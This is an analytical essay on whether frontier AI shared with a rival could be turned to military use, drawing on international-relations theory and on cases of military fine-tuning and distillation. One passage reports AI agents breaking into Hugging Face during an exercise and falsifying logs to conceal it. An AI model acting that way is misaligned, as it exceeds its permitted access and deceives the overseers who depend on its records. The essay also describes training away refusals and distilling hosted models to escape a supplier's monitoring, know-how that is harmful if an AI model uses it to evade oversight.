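# Can shared frontier AI be turned into military advantage?

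## What would be shared, and why would anyone share it with a rival?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can write text and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. For example, a model that helps a hospital read scans can, with some adaptation, help an army read satellite photographs. The United States and China lead in building these models, and each treats the other as its main military rival. A small number of writers on AI policy propose that a state with a lead in AI should share some of it, or some of what it yields, with other states, and some of these writers would include rivals. The obvious worry is that a rival would use what it receives for military purposes, and how serious that worry is depends first on what exactly is shared.

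### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability of its time. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text and other data, using an algorithm that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions more accurate. The weights fit on a few storage drives, and anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model and alter it. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival's armed forces can therefore get these models without any government having decided to share them.

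With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and users send it requests over a network. The supplier can monitor this traffic and cut it off. Training know-how is the methods, data recipes and engineering experience needed to build a frontier model. Much of it is in people's memories, so it spreads when staff change jobs as well as when documents leak.

Two techniques let a recipient get more out of a model than the supplier offered. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as contracts for a law firm or sonar recordings for a navy. It costs a small fraction of the original training, and it requires either the weights or a supplier willing to do the tuning as a service. Distillation is training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's answers to a very large number of questions. A customer with only hosted access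 can attempt it without the weights, which is one reason some of a model's capability can spread even if the supplier keeps the model on its own computers.

In international relations, a state's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets compared with having no deal, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its rival gets. Suppose a deal adds 10 units of wealth to state A and 15 to state B. Both gain in absolute terms, but B gains 5 more. Whether A should mind depends on convertibility, which is the share of a gain that a state can turn into military strength, and how quickly and cheaply it can do so. If B can convert only a hundredth of its 15 units over a decade, A can probably ignore the gap. If B can convert half of them within a year, while A can convert only a tenth of its 10, B's forces grow by 7.5 units and A's by 1, so A ends up richer than before but less safe.

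### What a state could share

Ordered by how much control passes to the recipient, from least to most, a state could share:

1. Finished benefits, such as a drug that an AI system helped to design or a flood forecast. The recipient gets the product and learns little about the model behind it.
2. Safety research, such as methods for testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or for keeping it under its operators' control.
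3. Hosted access to a model. The recipient can use the capability for as long as the supplier allows.
4. Weights. The recipient can copy the model, run it out of the supplier's sight and fine-tune it, and the supplier has no means of taking it back.
5. Training know-how. The recipient can build models of its own, including ones that the supplier never had, so the gain may keep growing after the deal has ended.

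Military value does not follow this order exactly. Missile defence would count as a finished product. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen's essay on how the US government could use AI benefits as a bargaining tool, includes it among the things Washington might offer but warns that it could upset deterrence between nuclear powers. A civilian chatbot, though further down the order, could easily have less military value.

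Each item also comes in weaker and stronger versions. Justen suggests a supplier could offer a narrow model built for healthcare or logistics instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind its best. It could filter the answers, slow the service down, or limit how many copies run at once. It could also share computing power instead of models, and restrict it to running existing models so that the recipient cannot train new ones. Hosted access can therefore range from an old, filtered and closely watched model to unrestricted use of the newest one, which would give the recipient much more.

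### Reasons for sharing with a rival

Most proposals treat sharing as compensation for restraint. A state that leads in AI may want others not to build dangerous systems, steal its weights, or develop frontier models at all. Justen takes one version from Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal for a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread harmful capabilities. Shared benefits would compensate them for accepting these limits. In Justen's version for competitors, the United States could supply narrow models that favour defence over attack in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American weights.

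Justen cites the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War, as a precedent. The precedent is weak here because that aid went to states Washington wanted as allies. Justen also acknowledges that if states expect payment for slowing down, they have a reason to speed up first so that they have more to sell. Each side also has to trust the other's promises. Justen's partial remedy is to proceed in small, reversible steps, so that China, for example, might halt a frontier programme without dismantling it and restart if Washington broke its word. That remedy may fail at a late stage, when it would matter most. A leading state whose AI had brought it close to military dominance could break its promises with little to fear, and a rival that foresaw this might refuse the deal at the outset.

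Reducing accidents is a more modest aim, and the one closest to current policy. An AI failure in one country can do damage in another. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, described two recent cases. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that pursue a task by acting on their own) built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

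Shared testing methods could make such failures rarer, and shared warnings could make them less likely to start a crisis. The leader gives up little by offering either, though tests that measure how well a model breaks into networks can also be used to train a model to do so. Reducing these risks is the only reason for sharing that requires nothing beyond the second item on the list.

The last reason to share is fear of a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be dangerous if the first state to build one gained a decisive military advantage. The argument that the United States must be first rests on that same assumption. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would see the project as a threat to its survival, and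 might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. Haste would also raise the risk that the developer loses control of a system that, by assumption, can overpower the armed forces of great powers. Even if the project stayed under control, its controllers would gain power that democratic checks could probably not contain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint break down. In a trust dilemma, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, so anything that changes those expectations has value.

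Katzke and Futerman recommend a verified agreement not to build superintelligence, which involves no sharing of technology. Justen gives a reason to share. If the United States wanted China to stop while American work went on, China might worry that Washington would later defect, keep sole control of a powerful technology and leave China with little to show for having stopped. A share in the technology would be a kind of insurance against this. The strength of this reason depends on the assumption that AI would give a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman adopt for the sake of argument and do not defend. They say that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep rough parity through their own work. China would then have less to fear, and there would be less reason to share the technology to reassure it.

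### Sharing benefits and sharing power

These reasons call for sharing very different things. Test methods may be enough to prevent accidents, but a state that gives up its own frontier programme will want much more. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between supplier and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance. Justen counts frontier weights, offensive military technology and a veto over major decisions about frontier AI as power, and would also count unmonitored access to the best American models. Money, infrastructure and monitored access count as benefits.

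Justen calls the distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power important but fuzzy, and gives the example of a very lucrative grant that the donor cannot revoke, which begins to look like power even though it is only money. The distinction also depends on a gift's effect, so nobody can classify an item without first estimating its convertibility. Monitored access is only a benefit if the monitoring works and the recipient cannot distil the model, and the same contract shares power if either condition fails. The two terms help describe what is at stake in a deal, but they cannot settle which deals are safe.

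A large bargain would be hard to strike, partly because the two sides value hosted access differently. A supplier prefers to give what it can take back, so hosted access suits it. To the recipient, a service that Washington can switch off is poor compensation for a programme that Beijing has shut down. Justen thinks stopping China's most advanced development might well take power-sharing, which is the kind of sharing that a rival's generals would value most.

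### Where relations stood in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, on a much smaller scale. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges during trade consultations in September. Later that month, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House, which prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

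The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the September round, and that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next. Whether that round took place is unconfirmed. The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said before that trip that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange of safety research is the closest thing to sharing on the public agenda.

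Even the incident channel is not ready to operate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. McGuire argued that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state that expects to catch up has little reason to give up its programme in exchange for shared AI.

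Both governments have tightened, or prepared to tighten, their controls. In mid-November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing has draft export rules of its own. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, also signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. It covers items that would give a hostile actor a substantial military or intelligence advantage, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet in *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). The signatories are thus deciding what to withhold by whether it could be turned into such an advantage. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that AI belongs to all humanity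 and that states should not form exclusive "small circles" around it.

No government is publicly known to be sharing frontier weights with a rival, though the evidence for this is indirect. Washington and Beijing have not announced any transfer of models. VOA reported that Trump does not want to share the American lead, and the experts it interviewed did not expect the two sides even to discuss technological cooperation.

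The only military commitment from the talks is thin. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The commitment covers only what each side does with its own technology. A deal to share frontier AI on civilian-only terms, meaning any terms that forbid the recipient to put it to military use, would require much more trust. It would depend on how easily the recipient could redirect what it gained to its armed forces, and on whether the supplier could rely on the limits meant to prevent that.

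## Why does it matter whether a gain can be turned into force?

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how dangerous it is for a state to gain less from a deal than its partner. Realists, who stress that no higher authority protects states, think the danger prevents many deals that would benefit both sides. Institutionalists think states care mostly about their own gains, and that fear of the other side cheating is a bigger obstacle to cooperation. Both camps wrote mainly about trade and security, but their reasoning applies to anything rivals might share.

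Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misunderstood what realists mean by anarchy, the absence of any government over governments. Realists worry that a partner might keep every promise, gain more from the deal, and become an enemy ten years later. Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the state's utility, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. If a deal gives the state 10 and its partner 20, U is 10 − 10k, so the state accepts only if k is below 1. Grieco expected k to be larger towards an old adversary than an old ally, and larger when the partner could easily convert its payoff into other kinds of power. Convertibility was therefore part of the realist case from early on, but Grieco treated it as one of several influences on k and did not work out how it operates.

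The institutionalists Keohane and Martin, replying in 1995 to the realist John Mearsheimer, described states as rational egoists with nobody to enforce their agreements. They expected such states to cooperate only where they have significant common interests, and thought institutions could help by supplying information and making promises more credible. The usual illustration is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in a political scientist's blog essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 3 by steady cooperation and 15 by steady defection, so players who expect to keep meeting have a reason to cooperate. The illustration is weak, as the essay also points out, because a player who can eliminate the other does not have to worry about the next round.

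### When force is an option

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains the disagreement without assuming that realist and institutionalist states want different things. In its model, two states trade over two rounds, choosing in each how far to open their markets. Each would most like to protect its own market while the other's stays open. Either state may also attack. Fighting is costly, but the state that gained more from earlier trade fights on better terms. Each state wants only as much as possible for itself, so it cares about the other's gains only when they threaten its own.

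When fighting would cause only small losses, the state that would gain less from a deal expects its partner to use the extra strength against it and take back more than the trade brought in. It refuses the deal, and to an observer it looks like a state that cares about rank. When fighting would cause large enough losses, an attack would leave even the stronger side worse off, so the same state accepts the same deal. Its preferences are identical in both cases, and only the losses from using force have changed. Concern for relative gains is therefore a result of the constraint that others may use force. A theory that starts by assuming a high or low value for Grieco's k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, leaves that concern unexplained.

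Powell's later bargaining model, in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), gives an exact condition for when a state prefers attacking to keeping what it has. Two states bargain over territory. One proposes a division, and the other can accept it, make a counteroffer, or attack. Offers alternate until one state accepts or attacks, and a war ends with one side taking everything. Suppose state B holds a share q of the territory, would win a war with probability p, and has a cost of fighting f, measured as a fraction of the whole territory's value. If B values territory in proportion to its size, fighting is worth p − f to it and keeping its share is worth q. B prefers to fight only if p − q > f, which means that its probability of winning must exceed its share of the territory by more than the cost of fighting.

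A shift in power does not have to lead to war. If each side knows what the other would lose by fighting, the state that is content with the present division offers just enough to make fighting not worth it, and the other accepts. In this model, bargaining breaks down only when the states are unsure how willing the other is to fight. A state can therefore lose a good deal from a shift in power without a war, and a supplier of AI should fear a series of concessions as much as an attack.

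The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so for an all-out war f is enormous and a modest change in p makes no difference. But f is relatively small for an attacker that launches a cyberattack on a port or harasses ships in disputed waters, so a few points of extra strength might be worth using there. New technology can also change f. If AI gave one side the means to disarm the other, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, f would collapse for that side, and even small differences in what each side had gained would matter a great deal.

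A smaller shift towards attack could be more damaging than a larger one. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter each other with little spending on arms. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. States do worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy spending on arms and any wars are long and destructive. Nobody knows how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence, and the effect may well differ between cyber operations and war at sea.

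### How a civilian gain becomes a military one

The political scientist Joanne Gowa explained how trade can add to military force. Trade lets each country concentrate on what it produces most efficiently, which frees workers, factories and money, some of which the government can then put into its armed forces. Gowa called this effect a security externality. An externality is a consequence of a deal that isn't reflected in its price. She concluded that states should trade more freely with allies than with adversaries, because an ally's added strength usually helps them too.

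Gowa's mechanism works even if the traded goods have no military use. A country that buys cheaper shoes abroad can move some of its shoemakers into shipyards. Similarly, a model that cut the cost of running China's hospitals and tax offices would leave Beijing with more money for missiles, even if no soldier ever used it. However well a supplier enforces civilian-only terms, they cover only the conversion of the model itself to military use, and the country can still put the money and workers it frees up into its military.

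The indirect route is slower. *Trade in War*, a book on why states trade with their enemies in wartime, focuses on a product's conversion time, which is the time a state needs to turn the gain from trading it into strength on the battlefield. This includes the time to make the transaction, transport the goods, produce something useful from them, and collect taxes on the proceeds. Diesel converts faster than crude oil, and cloth becomes a uniform sooner than raw cotton does. Gemstones that a country imports, sets into jewellery and sells abroad take very long to convert, because the government has to wait for its tax revenue and then buy weapons with it. Stockpiles add to the delay, because a company of soldiers that already has a month's supply of gunpowder gains nothing directly from more until the month is over.

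AI models are unusual on this scale because weights cross a border in hours, and armed forces that receive them directly don't have to wait for tax revenue. Most of the conversion time is the production stage, when the model is adapted and fitted into military systems, and its length depends on what else the forces have. The stockpile effect also applies. If China's own models are only months behind, an American model adds little until its users reach the limits of the Chinese ones. Finished benefits such as a new drug turn into force only slowly, through a richer economy.

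Some economists dispute that trade with an adversary must strengthen its military. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) model two countries that fight over productive resources, and find that trade reduces each country's incentive to arm, for any given level of arming by the other. If the countries start with a similar mix of resources, trade brings the usual economic gains and also reduces what they waste on conflict. If their resources differ enough, one may arm more heavily after trade begins, and trade may even leave the two worse off. The finding for countries with similar resources may not apply to AI, because the United States and its partners control much of the supply of advanced chips and China does not.

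### A worked example

In this illustrative example, state A has 60 units of strength and state B has 40. A deal to share technology would give A 10 units of benefit and B 20. A fraction c of each state's benefit, called convertibility, also adds to that state's strength. The two states then divide a prize worth 200, such as influence over a disputed region, in proportion to their strength. Without the deal, A has 60% of the strength and gets 120.

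With the deal, A has 60 + 10c units of strength out of a total of 100 + 30c. Its portion of the prize shrinks by 1,600c / (100 + 30c), and A accepts if that loss is smaller than the 10 units it gains directly.

| Case | A's share of strength | A's loss on the prize | A's net result | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 58.5% | 3.0 | +7.0 | accepts |
| c ≈ 0.77 | 55.0% | 10.0 | 0 | indifferent |
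| c = 1 | 53.8% | 12.3 | −2.3 | refuses |
| c = 1, but force settles the matter only half the time | 53.8% | 6.2 | +3.8 | accepts |

In every row, A wants as much as it can get, and B receives the same benefit, which is twice A's. A refuses only when B can turn nearly all of its benefit into strength and strength is almost certain to decide the division. At c = 1, A would accept the deal if it put the chance that force would decide the division below about 81%. Dividing A's loss by the 10-unit gap between the two benefits gives Grieco's k, which is 0.3 at c = 0.2 and 1.2 at c = 1. A state that seems unconcerned about its partner's gains in one deal and very concerned about them in another could be making the same calculation both times.

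Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade?*, study a fuller version of the choice in the last row. Two countries divide their resources between consumption, productive investment and arms, knowing that conflict is possible but not certain. They ask when one country would choose not to trade because of how trade would affect the future balance of power.

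The example also shows a weakness in the relative-gains argument. At c = 1 the deal fails by only 2.3 units. Splitting the same 30 units of benefit 11 to A and 19 to B would leave A slightly better off than with no deal, and B would still do very well. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes a related argument that anything important enough to fight over is divisible, so the contest is always over who gets which share, and the benefits that follow an agreement are a dividend on top. In the example, the 200 is the contested good, and the 10 and 20 are dividends that the two sides can use to settle the difference. A relative loss therefore blocks a deal only if the benefits can't be divided finely or one side can't rely on the other to compensate it. Both conditions are plausible for AI, because nobody can hand over 19/20 of a set of weights, and either China or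 the US would have to trust the other's promise of later compensation.

The least realistic assumption is that c is the same for both states. A country that leads in AI already has the technology it is sharing, and in return it may get a promise of restraint or a lower risk of accidents, neither of which adds much to its military strength. If none of A's 10 units can be turned into force, A becomes indifferent when B's c is about 0.45 instead of 0.77, and when B's c is 1, A loses 20 units of the prize. A leader that shares capability in return for safety therefore has less margin for error than the table suggests.

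In Powell's model, B can claim its extra 12.3 units only if its threat to use force is believable, which requires its cost of fighting to be below 12.3. If sharing would stop the day fighting began, and most of B's 20 units of benefit still lay in the future, losing them would by itself outweigh the 12.3. Sharing can be stopped this way if B has hosted access, but not if it has the weights. Even with hosted access, the threat of a cut-off wouldn't deter B if it had already distilled the model or expected to be cut off anyway.

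### Time to rearm

Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argued that the relative-gains case against trade ignores a state's ability to respond when it sees its rival growing stronger. If the state can match its rival's military build-up with only part of its gain from trade, it is still better off than without trade. Matching the build-up would take the whole gain only if the gains were divided very unequally, unless states spend a large fraction of their gains on arms. Morrow concluded that fear of relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals.

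In the example, suppose B spends 5 of its 20 units on arms. A then has to spend 7.5 of its 10 units to keep 60% of the total strength, which leaves it 2.5. A can keep that share until B spends a third of its gain, when A has to spend all of its own. Governments in peacetime usually spend a few per cent of national income on their armed forces, so Morrow's argument is strong for ordinary trade.

Morrow's argument has two weak points when applied to AI. One is that it assumes states must choose between arms and everything else, so each unit that B spends on arms is one it can't enjoy. A model's weights don't force that choice to the same degree, because one copy can run in a hospital while another runs in a headquarters. The chips that run them are scarce, so military use still takes some computing power away from other uses, but that loss may be small compared with the benefit. The worked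 example therefore lets a unit of benefit count twice.

The other weak point is time, because rearmament protects A only if it takes effect before B can exploit its advantage. According to *Trade in War*, it takes about 22 months to get from a metal bolt to a finished F-35 fighter. If B can adapt a model for cyber operations in weeks, building more aircraft in response will take too long. But the supplier would probably respond with software as well, and it has a head start there because it had the model first and may have newer ones. Morrow's argument therefore holds reasonably well if a leader shares an older model after putting better ones into its own forces, but poorly if it shares its newest model while its own forces are still slow to use it. The second case could easily happen, because private AI companies build the models and armies adopt them at their own pace.

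### Gains that build on themselves

The political scientist John Matthews argued in 1996 that states worry about relative gains mainly when gains are cumulative, meaning that doing better in one round makes a state more likely to do better in the next. Gains from most traded goods do not accumulate in this way, so states can tolerate unequal gains.

Suppose the deal at c = 0.2 goes ahead. It adds 2 units to A's strength and 4 to B's, and A's loss on the prize is 3.0. If both additions double every year while the civilian benefits stay at 10 and 20, A's loss is 5.7 after one year, 10.3 after two and 17.3 after three. By the second year, the loss exceeds A's civilian benefit of 10, and the deal has become a bad one for A. This happens because the military gains grow while the civilian benefits don't, so a supplier should worry about military gains that grow faster than civilian ones. If A's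 civilian benefit also doubled every year, it would reach 40 after two years, and A would still come out ahead despite the loss of 10.3.

Whether the gains from shared AI compound depends on what the supplier shares. A set of weights loses value as newer models come out. Training know-how can compound, and so can access to a model that speeds up AI research. But the leader's gains can compound too. If the leader's research accelerates faster than the recipient's, the recipient's gain from the deal may be small compared with the lead that would have opened up anyway. Matthews's condition therefore applies more to the deeper kinds of sharing than to a single transfer of a model, and it makes the early terms of a deal unusually hard to judge.

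Compounding gains do not necessarily lead to war. In Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states repeatedly divide territory, and the more a state holds now, the better its odds in a later war. Each concession strengthens the side that receives it, which leads to another demand. War still doesn't occur if the odds of winning change continuously with the amount of territory held. The weaker side prefers each small concession to fighting, though the concessions may add up to a large loss.

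If military strength rises smoothly with AI capability, a state that is falling behind has time to bargain, and the supplier can stop sharing when the trend turns against it. If strength jumped at some threshold, such as when an AI system could find every submarine or disable an opponent's command networks, a state would have a reason to act before its rival got there. Katzke and Futerman's fear that a nuclear power might strike data centres depends on such a jump. There is no agreed evidence that such a threshold exists. Depending on what the supplier hands over, sharing could move a rival towards such a threshold or remove the rival's reason to panic.

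### More than two states

The argument so far assumes there are only two states. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but that their effect fades quickly as the number of competitors rises. When there are many competitors, a state that refuses to trade with one rival falls behind all the others who do trade.

This effect can be strong. In the example, outside states with a combined strength of 100 units could also compete for the prize of 200 without taking part in the deal. A would then have 60 of 200 units, or 30%, before the deal and, at c = 1, 70 of 230, or 30.4%, after it. B would still gain more than A, but both would gain on the outsiders, so A's share of the prize would grow and it would have no reason to refuse. Outsiders with only about 7 units of strength would be enough to make A accept.

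This depends on the outsiders being independent. If they are A's allies and share its gains and losses, A's side goes from 160 of 200 units to 170 of 230 and loses 12.2 units of the prize, almost exactly the loss in the two-state case. That is closer to the position in AI, where two countries lead and many of the others with relevant technology are American allies or partners. The ten signatories of the declaration on the AI supply chain, for instance, are coordinating what they withhold. Snidal's argument applies more easily to suppliers. If a recipient can get a comparable model elsewhere, perhaps by downloading an open-weight one, a supplier that refuses to share loses the deal and barely weakens the rival. The number of independent suppliers at a given level of capability therefore matters more than the number of states in the world, and there are few such suppliers near the frontier.

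### Rivals that traded anyway

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, found little sign that relative gains mattered much in Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War or American trade with Japan before the Second. If states feared relative gains as much as realists suppose, these rivals should have traded very little. Liberman also faulted earlier studies that claimed to find such fears for not separating policies meant to protect security from policies meant to make the country richer. For example, a state may subsidise its aircraft industry simply for the profits.

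Liberman's explanation was that the world then had several great powers with fluid alliances, so a state that cut off trade with one rival could not be sure of improving its security. Liberman expected the world after the Cold War to have the same structure, and predicted that security fears would not hinder economic cooperation. That prediction has not held for AI. Washington has restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips, and now their remote use of them, on security grounds. The theory implies roughly this if the number of leading AI powers has fallen to two, so Liberman's history is a weak guide to a contest between the United States and China. Both of Liberman's cases also ended in war between the trading partners. They are evidence that states often ignored relative gains, but they don't settle whether that was wise.

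Trade can continue during a war. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that in most cases war had no significant effect on trade between the two sides. This is a weaker objection to the realists than it seems, because trade totals don't show which products were traded, though a state does have the most reason to worry about an opponent's strength when fighting it. According to *Trade in War*, governments decide product by product. They forbid trade in a product if the enemy could turn it into military strength before the war ends and if losing the trade would do little harm to their own long-term security. Otherwise they let it continue. American policy towards Japan fits this pattern reasonably well. Trade continued for years, and when Washington began to cut it in 1940 and 1941, it started with aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal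 and ended with oil.

The decision also depends on how long a government expects the conflict to last. Only a few products can be turned into military force in time to matter in a short war, but most can in a long one. Governments can badly misjudge how much trade helps an enemy. During the Crimean War, British officials treated trade with Russia as fairly safe because they wrongly believed that almost none of the profit reached the Russian government. If the United States expected a confrontation with China within two years, it would withhold anything that could quickly be turned into force, such as frontier weights that an armed force could adapt for cyber operations, but it could still share a cancer drug. If it expected a rivalry lasting decades, slower routes to military strength would matter too, including a Chinese economy that had grown richer with American help.

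## How is each kind of shared AI turned to military use?

How much work an army must do before it can use shared AI depends on what the supplier shared. A state that holds a model's weights already has a working model and must train it on military subjects. A customer of a hosted service must first copy the model's abilities off the supplier's computers. A state that has learned only the methods must build the model itself, which takes longest.

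### Weights

A general-purpose model's training data usually includes a lot about war but little about how one particular army words its orders or names its equipment. A recipient with the weights can fix this by fine-tuning. Its engineers collect military documents, turn them into questions with good answers, and train the model further on these examples, which shifts its weights slightly to fit the new material. They then copy the tuned model onto computers with no outside connection.

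In June 2024, six Chinese researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. The team fine-tuned Llama 13B, an early open-weight model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that the team claimed ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4. The team did not explain how it had measured performance or say whether any unit was using ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm the model's abilities.

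Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done that training, and fine-tuning always uses far less data. The missing performance measure is a better reason for doubt. Meta also had an interest in playing the case down, since its policy of releasing weights was being strongly criticized in Washington at the time.

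ChatBIT is now mostly of historical interest because Chinese open-weight models have taken Llama's place. By late 2025, several PLA procurement documents named DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's summary of a Reuters analysis.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in much more detail. It reports an American project at a company that builds offline models for military users. The researchers tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI had released in August 2025, on 1.6 million examples written by other language models. One model summarised each military document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and another checked every pair and passed, corrected or discarded it. The researchers then ran more than 40 full tuning runs to find settings that worked. The finished model runs on a laptop with no network, and the paper came out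 less than three months after OpenAI released the original.

FitzGerald and colleagues say that their tuned model matches or beats GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, on military questions. Their evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. They compared the models on four tests at three levels of effort. Of the 12 comparisons, the tuned model was clearly better in three and clearly worse in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. On a small test, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the models are equal. On the cyber test, which had 142 questions, the tuned model's error rate at medium effort was 39% higher than GPT-5's, yet the researchers count this as a tie. The company also keeps its tests secret, and another language model marked the answers. The results on the largest test, which had 5,000 questions, are more convincing.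 On that test, the tuned model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns only knowledge. FitzGerald and colleagues say they aimed to add military knowledge and were not trying to improve the model's reasoning. When they added examples of step-by-step reasoning to the training data, the results got worse. Tuning of this kind can teach a small model which tourniquet an army manual recommends, but it probably won't make the model much better at planning an operation or finding a flaw in software. Those abilities come mainly from the original training, so a frontier model's weights would be worth much more to a rival than a small model's, even though the tuning would be similar.

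Military text is easy to find. In *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean team that includes staff of the defence company Hanwha Systems built a defence model from public American military doctrine and ten years of defence news. They trained an existing model further on the raw documents, then on questions with answers, and finally on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. If South Korean researchers can do this with American manuals, Chinese researchers can too, and the PLA can add its own classified documents.

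General-purpose models also tend to refuse requests that look harmful, and soldiers have to make many such requests. FitzGerald and colleagues had not solved this problem and were still working out how to measure refusals. A recipient of a shared model would have to train away these refusals as well.

A team of about 20 people, such as the one that wrote *EdgeRunner 20B*, can therefore convert a small model to military use in a few months, and faster once it has built its tools. A frontier model takes more computing power to tune and a rack of servers to run, but the steps are much the same. The supplier can't undo the conversion. Meta's terms forbade military use of Llama, but Meta had few ways to enforce those terms because anyone could download the weights. A government that gave weights privately to a single recipient would have little more control. Even an outdated model can be useful.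 For example, Llama 13B was over a year old when the ChatBIT team described its work.

### Outputs of a hosted model

An army can use a hosted model directly, perhaps through a civilian front, for work that isn't secret. Relying on one is risky, because the supplier could read every request and could end the service when the army needs it most. Distillation gets around both problems. Engineers send a strong model (the teacher) questions about the task they care about, discard the poor answers, and train a smaller model (the student) on the rest. The army no longer needs the teacher once training ends.

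Companies routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) gave the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer a faster and cheaper service. Academics also distil commercial models for research. The dispute between Washington and Beijing concerns customers who distil models without permission.

Su and McMillan (2023), of the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, show in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* how few resources it takes to distil a model for a narrow task. They wanted a tool that describes a piece of code in one sentence, for organisations that can't send their code to an outside company. In June 2023 they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 describe 2.15 million pieces of open-source code. In their survey, programmers preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions to those by the code's original writers in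 80% of comparisons, so the descriptions made good training material. They then trained a student model on these descriptions. It had 350 million weights, small enough to run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on this one task. If each request and answer came to about 250 tokens, the full set of descriptions would have cost around $1,100 at OpenAI's price at the time, roughly $0.002 per thousand tokens.

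Six members of the PLA's Unit 96941 in Beijing did almost the same thing. In *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they used GPT-3.5's answers to train an open-source model to describe code. Their abstract follows Su and McMillan's nearly sentence by sentence, and the model they trained also has 350 million weights. They give the same reason for the work, that many organisations can't accept sending their code to an untrusted third party.

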